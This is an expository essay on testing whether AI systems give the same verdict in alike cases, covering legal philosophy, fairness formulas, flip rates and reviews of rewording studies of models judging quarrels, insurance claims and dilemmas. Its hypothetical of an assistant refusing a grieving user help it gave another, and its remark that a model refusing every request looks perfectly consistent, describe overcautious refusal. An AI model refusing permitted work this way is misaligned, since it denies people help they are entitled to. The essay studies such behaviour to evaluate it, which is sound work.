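# Measuring Whether AI Systems Judge Similar Cases Alike

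## What it means to treat like cases alike

A decision-maker is consistent when it gives the same decision in cases that are alike in every respect that matters. People have long expected this of judges, examiners and loan officers, and now expect it of AI systems that decide whether to fulfil a request, whether a post breaks a platform's rules, or who was at fault in a quarrel. Researchers measure consistency by comparing a system's decisions with one another, so they don't need an answer key, which moral and legal questions often lack. In what follows, a *case* is a described situation or request that calls for a decision, and a *verdict* is the decision on it: approve or deny, comply or refuse, at fault or not at fault.

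Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that her mother has died, that she has her mother's phone, and that she wants to get past the lock screen to save the family photographs. A second user sends the same message about her father. The assistant explains the steps to the first user and refuses the second.

People can disagree about whether an assistant should help here, because it cannot check the story and a thief could tell the same one. But no sensible rule about locked phones depends on which parent died, so the right verdict is the same in both cases and the assistant got at least one wrong. Someone might reply that both verdicts were permissible. In that case neither is an error on its own, but the assistant still denied the second user help it gave the first, with no good reason for the difference.

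The pair does not show which verdict was the mistake. It also does not prove that the word "father" caused the refusal. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so this model might have refused the first user on another try.

### The principle and the charge that it is empty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces the principle to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and *Politics*. Under this principle, two people who have equal status in some relevant respect must receive equal treatment in that respect. Some philosophers consider this a rule of rationality, so that treating equal cases unequally without sufficient reason is incoherent. Others consider it a rule of justice, under which the decision-maker owes the people affected a justification based on the facts of their situation.

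In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the precept "treat like cases alike" is central to justice but, taken alone, an "empty form". People always resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, so the precept gives no guidance until someone settles which resemblances count. A court does no injustice by treating red-haired murderers like other murderers, but it would by treating the sane and the insane the same. The precept itself doesn't specify that sanity matters and hair colour doesn't. Hart concluded that justice has a constant part, the precept, and a shifting part, the criterion of likeness, much as "tall" has one meaning but a different standard for children and for men.

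An official who applies a statute can find the relevant features in its text. A critic of the statute has to identify them some other way. The statute's purpose may help. For example, if a law exists to relieve poverty, then need is relevant. Beyond that, Hart expected disagreement, because people with different moral outlooks will pick different features. The evaluator of an AI system sometimes has a written policy to consult, as the official does, and sometimes has to decide which features are relevant without relying on one, as the critic does.

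The law professor Peter Westen took the point much further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). Steven Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982) lays out the steps of Westen's argument. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the principle applies to nobody, because no two people are. If it means alike in some respect, everyone must get the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. The principle has to mean people who are alike in a *morally relevant* respect. But anyone who calls a respect morally relevant has already adopted a standard that prescribes some treatment for people with that feature. Applying that standard to each person produces equal treatment without any mention of equality. Westen advised dropping the rhetoric of equality altogether.

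Several legal scholars replied to Westen. Chemerinsky, in *In Defense of Equality* (1983), held that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. People still need it to object to a difference in treatment. Burton replied that rules are empty in the same way. If a state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, the First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether an effigy is speech. A court has to decide whether hanging one is more like criticising the governor in public or more like hanging a person. If needing outside judgments of likeness is a reason to reject equality, it is also a reason to reject rules, which would leave nothing to reason with.

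Waldron, in *The Substance of Equality* (1991), a review of a later book by Westen, granted that most quarrels over equality are really about which criterion to use, but denied that people are free to choose any criterion they like. A red-haired guest who announces that redheads should get more cake has picked the criterion for its result, which disqualifies it. Waldron's harder example concerns a government with too few gas masks for everyone it governs. It could favour citizens or rescue workers, and could apply either rule evenly. Yet only the rescue-worker rule offers something to the people who go without, since any of them may need rescuing. Equal concern for everyone's interests therefore gives a reason to choose between the rules that even application does not.

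Peters agreed with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, but found a version that is not tautological, in which the treatment one person has received is itself a reason that bears on later treatment. Under this version, earlier mistakes also carry weight, because a verdict counts simply because someone gave it.

For the purpose of measurement, Westen seems right that the principle depends on a prior standard but wrong that the standard makes it superfluous. The argument works only if anyone who can say which features matter can also say what treatment they call for. An evaluator of AI systems can often say only a little about which features matter and nothing about the right treatment. She may be certain that the sex of the dead parent is irrelevant and have no settled view about locked phones. She can then check whether a system gives the same verdict for a mother and a father,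 even though she can't grade either verdict.

Every consistency test depends on a list of *relevant features*, the facts that should affect the verdict under the standard being applied, and someone has to defend that list. (Formal work on precedent uses a narrower notion, the *factor*, which is a feature that always counts toward the same verdict.) Cases that share their relevant features are *analogous*, however much they differ in wording, persons or subject matter. If the list leaves out something that matters, such as the age of the person asking, the test will count a proper distinction as an inconsistency.

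### Putting likeness into a formula

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they wrote the principle down as mathematics. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), were concerned with systems that sort people, for instance for credit offers or university places. Their definition, now usually called individual fairness, has three ingredients. A function M assigns to each individual x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. A distance d(x, y) expresses how different two individuals are for the task at hand; it is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it is zero between an individual and itself. A second distance, D, compares two distributions over outcomes. The system is fair if, for every pair x and y,

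D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

In words, the verdicts may differ no more than the cases do. One choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. When the only outcomes are approval and denial, this is the difference between the two probabilities of approval. Suppose a bank's system approves one applicant with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, so the verdicts are 0.3 apart. The system meets the condition for that pair if the applicants are 0.4 apart, but not if they are 0.1 apart. The two users with the locked phones are at distance zero, so the assistant must help both with the same probability.

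Total variation is not very sensitive to differences in rare outcomes. If a system refuses one kind of request 1% of the time and a near-identical kind 3% of the time, the distance is only 0.02, even though the system refuses the second kind three times as often. Dwork and colleagues preferred a measure based on ratios, which divides one probability by the other for each outcome and takes the largest logarithm of the results. On that measure the two kinds of request are about 1.1 apart, which is a large distance because similar individuals should be well below 1 apart.

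Suppose eleven loan applicants are lined up, each at distance 0.1 from the next, with the first a clear denial and the last a clear approval. A system with a fixed cut-off must put two neighbours on opposite sides of it. Their verdicts are then at distance 1, although the applicants are only 0.1 apart, which violates the condition. The only way to satisfy it is to raise the probability of approval by 0.1 at each step, so that chance decides the outcome for everyone in the middle. A bank that prefers a fixed cut-off must accept violations near it. Testers may therefore find different verdicts on two close cases simply because the system uses a cut-off, but that does not excuse different verdicts on cases that differ in nothing relevant.

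Anyone with access to the system can estimate the distance between verdicts by submitting each case many times and counting the results. The distance between cases, d(x, y), is harder to establish because it is a judgment about what matters, which running the system can't provide. Dwork and colleagues called justifying this metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, it would capture the truth about who is similar to whom. In practice, they expected it to be society's best current approximation, public and open to revision, and perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They pointed out that institutions already use rough metrics, such as credit scores, though a credit score ranks people by quality and so is not quite a measure of similarity. They also considered asking a panel of experts about pairs of individuals, but left open how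 many questions it would take to approximate the whole metric well.

Later papers return to the problem of defining similarity. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what "similar" means in the definition and where the metric should come from, and mentions a human arbiter as one alternative. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that what counts as similar changes with the context, and that policymakers would have to define the distance, which is difficult. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), the metric will often not be a simple function of the features a learning system sees, so two applicants can look the same in the data but differ in something that matters. The metric d now plays the role of Hart's shifting criterion and is just as contestable.

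A tester can avoid much of this by building pairs whose distance is zero by design, as with the mother and the father. For each pair, she has to defend only the claim that the difference is irrelevant, without specifying the rest of the metric.

### Consistent and wrong

A system can always satisfy the condition of Dwork and colleagues by giving everyone the same distribution over outcomes, as they note. An assistant that refuses every request therefore treats like cases alike, and so does one that decides every request by tossing a fair coin, though neither looks at the facts. For this reason, Dwork and colleagues pair the constraint with a loss function, which measures how undesirable it is to give each individual each outcome, and look for the mapping with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the constraint.

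Philosophers of law make the same distinction. Hart observed that officials can apply an unjust law, such as one that bars people from parks because of their colour, with complete impartiality. Waldron repeats William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, treating everyone equally but doing them a great wrong.

When both cases in a pair have the same right answer, the number of pairs that receive different verdicts sets a minimum on the number of errors, but matching verdicts can still be wrong. Suppose a system judges 100 such pairs, choosing between two possible verdicts, and splits on 12 of them. Each split pair contains exactly one error, so at least 12 of the 200 verdicts are wrong and accuracy is at most 94%. In each of the other 88 pairs, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong, so accuracy could be as low as 6%. If no pairs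 split, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Three comparisons

The word "inconsistent" covers three different findings, and they call for different remedies.

An evaluator can submit the same case to the same system twice, which requires no list of relevant features because the submissions are identical. If the verdicts differ, the cause is randomness in the system or its setting. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), an essay that compares AI models with judges, mentions the usual source, a degree of randomness called temperature that developers add so that a model does not always produce its most probable output. The rate at which verdicts differ between identical submissions is the *noise floor*, which evaluators need in order to interpret the other measurements.

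An evaluator can also give one system two analogous cases. This test requires the list of relevant features, and a difference in verdicts counts against the system only to the extent that it exceeds the noise floor.

A researcher can also give one case to several raters, whether people or models. This method, too, doesn't require her to judge whether different cases are alike. If the raters disagree, they may hold different standards, or the rule they are applying may be unclear. Statisticians summarise the disagreement with agreement coefficients, which correct for the agreement expected by chance.

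Good results on one comparison, such as consistency across cases, do not imply good results on another, such as agreement between raters. If one rater always helps with a dead relative's phone and another never does, each treats like cases alike, but they disagree on every case. If two raters both help after a mother's death and refuse after a father's, they agree perfectly, but both are inconsistent. According to Caputo, a single AI reviewer would probably apply a principle more predictably than a crowd of human reviewers, who get tired and read words differently. Caputo adds that the crowd's varied readings may cover unusual cases that a uniform reading of the core meaning leaves out.

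### When decided cases stand in for rules

Consistency matters in any system that makes decisions, and it matters more where developers specify the system's behaviour through examples. Much work on alignment, the effort to make AI models act in line with human values, starts from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a list of principles guides the feedback on which a model trains. Caputo worries that such principles are vague, since a developer who tells a model to be "just" leaves the model to determine what justice requires in a new situation. Common-law judges face a similar gap between general words and particular facts, and they fill much of it with precedents, past cases whose recorded verdicts guide later ones.

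In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed something similar for AI. (Two of them had separately studied precedents as a guide for human and AI judgments in *Case Law Grounding*.) The team's process starts from real or realistic questions to an AI system. For legal advice, they gathered 33 questions, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. They then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who looked at five styles of response, from a content warning to a specific answer with facts, and discussed which were appropriate and what that depended on. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and wants a legal strategy. The experts' "key dimensions" for it included where the company operates, whether minors play, what kind of data it collects and whether its advertisers also collect data.

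Those dimensions are a list of relevant features, and the kinds of people who supplied them are named, so they can be asked for their reasons. The team next had the language model GPT-4 write variants of each question, changing one dimension at a time. For the game company, it wrote one version in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect it independently, and one in which they share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each style of response would be, and correct the variants where needed.

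Caputo, who began working with this team after writing the essay, objects to the experts' role. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he argues that any case is like and unlike any other in infinitely many ways, so whoever picks the dimensions has already narrowed what the cases can mean. He would have the public deliberate about the dimensions instead. The public, rather than experts, would then have to defend the list, but a list would still be needed.

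Such a collection can contain contradictions that nobody intended. The team assigns cases to raters at random, so different people may judge two analogous cases, and a disagreement between raters then looks like a distinction between cases. The variants also differ in more than the chosen dimension. In one, the user "runs" a company with a wide user base, while in another the user is "the proprietor" of one with a large footprint, and a rater or a model might respond to those differences. Feng and colleagues left tests of the repository's consistency across models to future work.

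Suppose a repository contains both locked-phone cases, the mother's with the verdict "comply" and the father's with "refuse", and a third user asks about a grandmother's phone. A model could cite the first case to help or the second to refuse, so the repository gives no guidance on this question. Adding more examples would not help unless someone also found and resolved the conflict.

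## Rewording a case and counting changed verdicts

The requests about the mother's phone and the father's phone make up a *paired-case test* with one pair. In this kind of test, a tester gives a system two cases that are related in a known way and checks whether the verdicts are related as they should be. One pair proves little, so testers run hundreds or thousands. In the simplest version, the pair describes the same case in different words, so the verdicts should match.

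The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know what a program's correct output is. A programmer who can't verify a program's answer for the sine of 1.3 can still check that it gives the same answer for the sine of π − 1.3. CheckList, a method Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for testing language software, applied the idea to text by making small edits that should leave the output unchanged.

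The tester collects cases, preferably real ones that include some hard calls. She then edits each case in ways that should not matter under the standard being applied, such as swapping in a synonym or mentioning the weather. Most testers now have a language model write the edits, so someone has to check that the relevant facts are unchanged. The tester submits both versions in separate conversations with the same settings and records the verdicts. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the verdict changed. If the verdict changes in 60 of 500 pairs, the flip rate is 12%.

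*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, instead counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. The share of flipped questions therefore grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, ten of them will flip about 40% of questions.

### Subtracting the noise

To separate the effect of an edit from the noise floor, suppose a system approves version one of a case with probability p and version two with probability q, and the tester submits each once. The verdicts differ if the system approves version one and denies version two, or the reverse, so

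probability of a flip = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If she submits version one twice, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For version two it is 2q(1 − q). The average of these is the noise floor for the pair, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the probability of a flip leaves

p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

If a model gives a particular verdict with probability p = 0.9 on version one and q = 0.7 on version two, the flip rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Two runs on the same version give different verdicts 18% of the time for version one and 42% for version two, an average of 30%. Noise therefore accounts for 30 of the 34 percentage points, and the edit accounts for the other 4, which is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

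Those 4 points are easy to misread because the edit lowered the chance of approval by 20 points, which is the figure that matters to someone whose request is denied. Over a set of cases, the subtraction gives the average of (p − q)². An excess of 4 points could therefore mean that the chance of approval shifted by 20 points in every case, or that one case in 25 reversed completely and the rest didn't change. The tester has to look at individual cases to find out which.

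Both versions need repeats. In the example, a tester who repeated only version one would subtract 18 points and report an excess of 16, while one who repeated only version two would subtract 42 and report −8. With more than two possible verdicts, the same algebra gives an excess equal to half the sum, over all verdicts, of the squared difference between the two versions' probabilities of that verdict.

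*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used this kind of subtraction to study 25 language models as judges of other text. Each of the 880 items went to a judge four times, twice with instruction A and twice with a reworded instruction B. One pair of instructions differed in asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". After subtracting the judges' own noise, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they assessed factual accuracy, 4.5 points when they picked the better of two responses, and 3.4 points when they picked the more relevant of two passages. When the study allowed for the tendency of models from one company to share weaknesses, only the coherence and accuracy results clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold it had set for a meaningful effect.

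The subtraction can make a noisy system look more stable than it is. On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B always repeated its verdict when the instruction was identical and kept it 66.8% of the time after rewording, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its verdict only 67.0% of the time on identical instructions and 61.6% after rewording, a loss of 5.4 points. By the difference alone, DeepSeek looks six times as stable, although it gave matching verdicts less often in both conditions. This happens because noise limits how large the excess can be. If p is 0.5, q can differ from it by at most 0.5, so the excess cannot exceed 25 points, whereas a system with p = 1 could show an excess of 100. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret any result where a judge repeats its own verdict less than 90% of the time. That rule seems sensible, and anyone comparing systems needs the noise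 floor as well as the difference.

An excess over the noise floor shows that the edit changed verdicts, but an edit changes several things at once. Replacing "mother" with "father" changes both the parent's sex and the wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When one sentence was paraphrased instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The paper also reanalysed a study of medical triage with two Llama models. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded the noise from repeated sampling, but 12 of those were statistically indistinguishable from a paraphrase that changed the same amount of text.

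Someone looking for sex bias should therefore compare the sex swap with a paraphrase. The paraphrase result is also evidence of inconsistency in itself, because a patient's answer shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of words, whether or not sex played a part.

Flip rates can also miss real effects. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-32B predicted from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's sex to female reduced the model's log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, but the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase rate by only 0.7 percentage points, because the model usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. Testers who can see the model's probabilities should compare those directly.

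### How many times to ask

A *borderline case* is one on which a system gives different verdicts when asked repeatedly, or on which competent people disagree. Finding such cases takes more than two or three runs, because a system that approves a request half the time will still give three identical verdicts in a row one time in four. The chance falls to one in 16 for five runs and one in 512 for ten.

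Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), with five runs at each of four temperatures, and recorded whether each model refused, partly complied or complied. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the usual verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Three runs raised agreement to about 95% at the higher temperatures, and Larsen recommends ten when pooling verdicts across temperatures. Instability varied greatly by topic. Of 112 requests involving copyright, 89% produced a minority verdict in more than a fifth of runs, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. These models are much less capable than current ones, so the percentages may not apply to newer models, but ten runs is a reasonable minimum for deciding whether a case is borderline.

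Measuring how far an edit moved one particular case takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 in the probability of a given verdict, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 60 runs of each version. For a fall from 0.6 to 0.4, she needs nearly 100, because verdicts vary more from run to run in that range. For an average over thousands of cases, two runs of each version are enough, because errors on individual cases largely cancel. She should decide in advance whether she wants to make claims about individual cases or about the average.

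Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise but does not remove it. In Larsen's data, 5% to 12% of requests still received different labels across five runs at that setting. Some of this variation came from tiny differences in arithmetic on graphics processors, and some came from the model that labelled the responses.

Some noise can affect a whole run, and counting more cases won't reveal it. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between two complete runs of the same tests, and notes that two runs can't show whether the whole service was performing badly during one of them. A tester who submits all the originals on Monday and all the edits on Tuesday has the same problem, which she can reduce by submitting a mix of both versions each day.

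### Retelling everyday quarrels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest rewording test of moral verdicts in this group, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each post: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released between September 2024 and April 2025. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that there was too little information to judge.

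Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 edited versions of each post. Three were surface edits, which removed an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant one. Two were point-of-view edits, which rewrote the whole post, once in the first person without the forum's slang and once in the third person. The other six were persuasion edits, which added or replaced a sentence, for instance to have the narrator admit guilt or say that friends approved.

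Two people checked 100 of the edits, and both found that all 100 kept the core conflict. According to the paper, 94% passed every check. But one rater noted unintended changes in 19 edits and still passed 99 overall, while the other noted them in 8 and passed 95, so an edit could evidently pass despite unintended changes. The raters also agreed on which edits had such changes no more often than chance would predict. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the edits preserved the core conflict, but much weaker evidence that they made no unintended changes.

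The researchers ran each unedited post three times, took the most common verdict as the reference, and counted a flip when the verdict on an edited version differed from it. Across all 11 edits, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. The rate was 7.5% for surface edits, 10.8% for persuasion edits and 24.3% for point-of-view edits.

| Model | Surface flips | Point-of-view flips | Three runs not unanimous | Estimated noise in one new verdict |
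|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface flips are largely within the noise floor, but their floor appears to be the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous. That is too high for the comparison, because any of the three runs can disagree with the others, while a flip depends on one new verdict. If a model has two possible verdicts and gives its usual one 95% of the time, three runs will fail to be unanimous 14% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority of those three less than 6% of the time. In general, with two possible verdicts, the chance that a new run differs from the majority is between a third and two-thirds of the chance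 that three runs are not unanimous. The last column of the table applies that range, which is approximate because the study had five verdicts.

On these estimates, surface edits changed more verdicts than noise can explain for GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen, while DeepSeek's changes could all be noise. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the changes exceed even the floor the authors used. So irrelevant details affected the verdicts of at least some models, though not by much.

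The excess flips here are on a different scale from those in *JudgeSense*, which compares one verdict with another. If a model gives its usual verdict with probability p before an edit and q after it, and the tester knows which verdict is usual, the flips beyond noise come to p − q. Comparing two single verdicts, as *JudgeSense* does, gives (p − q)² instead. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would therefore count as 20 percentage points here and 4 in *JudgeSense*.

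Flips were concentrated in some posts and some verdicts. The authors asked each model about 200 posts 15 times and measured how spread out the verdicts were using normalised entropy,

NE = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where K is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. It is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over all five. A post with 12 runs for one verdict and 3 for another scores about 0.31. Posts with higher entropy flipped more often after editing. The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 across the models, while the body gives 0.23 to 0.49. The lower figures are the ones to rely on, because the authors calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. If the same run enters both calculations, an odd verdict in that run raises both and inflates the correlation.

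Verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault were the least stable. The paper reports flip rates of 54.0% when the original verdict blamed no one, 50.6% for everyone, 29.8% for the narrator alone and 8.9% for the other party alone. These rates can't all be right if the overall rate is 12.4%. The other party alone was at fault in 55.6% of the original verdicts, so even if all the rest had flipped at 29.8%, the lowest of the other three rates, the overall rate would be about 18%. The ranking is plausible and fits the entropy results, but the percentages are not reliable enough to quote. Of all flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

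The persuasion edits should be counted separately because they can add relevant facts, such as the narrator's admission that he has done this before. One case was odd, though. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious, and three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

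### Whether the narrator should matter

The 24.3% flip rate looks like the study's clearest finding because it is far above any estimate of the noise, but its cause is less clear. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person edit did not change the point of view, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts. That edit removed the forum's slang and changed the closing question, and the models received different instructions to match, with labels such as "at fault" in place of the forum's abbreviations. The third-person edit made similar changes and also replaced the narrator, and it flipped 27.3%. The difference of 6 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of changing the narrator, though the third-person version also had instructions to describe events neutrally.

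Point-of-view edits also changed far more text than surface edits, which changed one sentence. Yang and colleagues found that the amount of changed text affects verdicts even when the paraphrase is harmless. On one triage question, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its verdicts when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. A fair test would compare the third-person version with a first-person paraphrase that changes as many words and keeps the same question and labels.

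*Framing Matters* (2026) compared retellings with plain paraphrases. On average across the models, retellings that reflected particular values changed verdicts 21 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, while more vivid retellings changed them no more often. This suggests that models respond much more to the attitude in a retelling than to its style, although the attitude may carry information.

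Even if a cleaner experiment found that models judge a quarrel differently when a third person describes it, the models might not be inconsistent. Fault in a quarrel depends on what people did, which doesn't change with the narrator, but a model has only the account. A careful reader may discount claims in a first-person account because the writer is an interested party, or may notice remorse in its tone. A neutral retelling removes both cues. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such rewrites can alter how much a story emphasises someone's intentions or agency. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists research showing that people's moral judgments also shift with framing and with closeness to those involved. This makes the models' behaviour less strange but doesn't justify it, since people can be inconsistent too.

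It seems fair to treat point of view as irrelevant when the question is who was at fault and both versions state the same facts with the same certainty. But if the retelling also removes tone and self-interest, a changed verdict might be reasonable. The flip rate doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

A sharper test presents the same quarrel as told by each party. However much weight a narrator's account deserves, two opposed narrators can't both be the wronged party, so a model should not side with both. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a benchmark of this kind, ELEPHANT, and reports that its base model sided with the narrator in both versions 45.3% of the time.

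### Changing only the question

A tester can also keep the case's wording and change how she asks for the verdict, which avoids losing facts in rewriting. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried this on 1,200 texts from their collection, 100 of them unedited. On the unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt (the part of the input where developers usually put standing instructions) changed 22.5%. When they removed the instructions and let the models reply freely, 55% changed.

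They conclude that the form of the request matters more than any other factor they tested. However, their sample makes the effect look larger than it would be on ordinary posts, because it contained equal numbers of each main verdict. The stable verdict, that the other party was at fault, therefore made up a quarter of the sample instead of more than half. The 55% is also unreliable because a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, had to infer a verdict from each free reply. In a check on 59 replies, it matched one human rater 48% of the time and the other 56%, so some of those flips must be misreadings. Still, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, which suggests that models asked for nothing in particular tend to offer support and advice rather than blame.

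Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, were only slightly more stable. The fairest comparison is between versions of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured forms of the request for 69.2% of texts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's figures were 61.3% for its reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4% and GPT-4.1 only 58.9%, but these are quite different models, so reasoning may not explain the gap. The models' chains of thought contained more checking and reconsidering on the texts where verdicts varied most, probably because hard cases cause both.

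Legal questions are a useful comparison because how a question is asked could affect who gets paid. In 2024 the US federal judge Kevin Newsom described asking chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable such answers are, using 138 short insurance scenarios. In one, a policy covers accessories in the car, a minor accident damages the driver's GPS device, and the model has to say whether the driver can claim.

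They asked about each scenario in nine ways. Some changes were simple, such as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes", or swapping options A and B. Other versions asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with the statement that the person was not covered. A consistent system would reach the same conclusion all nine times, even if that sometimes meant answering "no" instead of "yes". Across 15 models, this happened in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, and random answers would have produced about 8.

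The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling does not explain the changed verdicts. Many models had a fixed answering habit that was bound to produce different verdicts across the nine versions. A model that always answers "yes", and always picks A when there are lettered options, will find for coverage in five versions and against it in four. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. GPT-4 was much more consistent, giving the same verdict on at least eight of the nine versions in 68 scenarios, though on all nine in only 5. Without the four versions that most often produced the minority verdict, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all five remaining versions in 92 of the 138 scenarios.

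Much of the near-total failure therefore comes from small models and awkward questions. The 15 models included GPT-2, released in 2019, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The rest were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Ministral and Gemma families, nearly all from 2024. None of the 15 was a reasoning model. The people used for comparison saw only one form of the question, so we can't know how often they would have made mistakes when disagreeing with a negative statement.

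The scoring may also have contributed, because Purushothama and colleagues read each verdict from the probabilities of the first word of the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks and argued that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from probability-based scoring and rigid matching of answers. Purushothama and colleagues did check the generated text for mismatches, which reduces the concern. Their study is good evidence against relying on one phrasing with models of that generation, but it provides little evidence about current models.

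Newer models still have the problem in a subtler form. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, several of them from 2026. A model that says "no" too often might disapprove of the action, favour the word "no", or favour whichever option comes last. Huang separated these explanations by asking each question in both directions, "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", with "yes" printed first in half the trials and "no" first in the other half. A model's verdict changes with the direction of the question if it favours a word, and with the printed order if it favours a position.

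With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined pull of −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible, made up of −0.70 toward the word "no" and −0.21 toward the last option. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased in the same setting, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced their order, Luna showed a pull of +0.42 toward whichever verdict was affirmative. A tester who only reversed the question would have ranked Luna among the best models. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's combined pull by 0.70 and Luna's pull toward the affirmative verdict from 0.42 to 0.22, so it helped these models more than the older ones van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, though unevenly.

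Huang's analysis also explains why flips gather in borderline cases. Let θ be how strongly a model favours an action, m the push from the question's format, and s how gradually its verdicts change as θ changes. The probability of endorsing the action under the two formats is then

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose m/s is 0.4. When θ is zero and the model is undecided, changing the format moves the probability from 40% to 60%. When θ/s is 4, the same change moves it from 97.3% to 98.8%. A set of easy cases will therefore give almost any system a low flip rate, and testers should report how many of their cases were close calls.

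One remedy is to have models state a decision in their own words instead of choosing from fixed answers. Huang did this and used two other models to classify the replies. The models committed to a course of action in about 97.5% of replies, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies both scored. Free replies worked far better here than in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, probably because Huang set out two courses of action and asked for a decision.

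Developers can also train a model to change its verdicts less often, but that may not improve its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, reversing the order of the options changed the base model's verdict in 14.3% of highly ambiguous moral scenarios. Training reduced this to 6.6%, but the model sided with both narrators of a quarrel 44.0% of the time, hardly less than before. Adding four arbitrary worked examples to the untrained model's prompt reduced order flips further, to 4.3%, but the rate of siding with both narrators rose to 48.8%. Only examples chosen for the purpose substantially reduced both rates, to 2.1% and 26.8%.

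## Testing whether the model responds to facts that should matter

A system that denies every request has a flip rate of zero. It passes every test in which two versions of a case should receive the same verdict, so these tests cannot detect that it ignores what users wrote.

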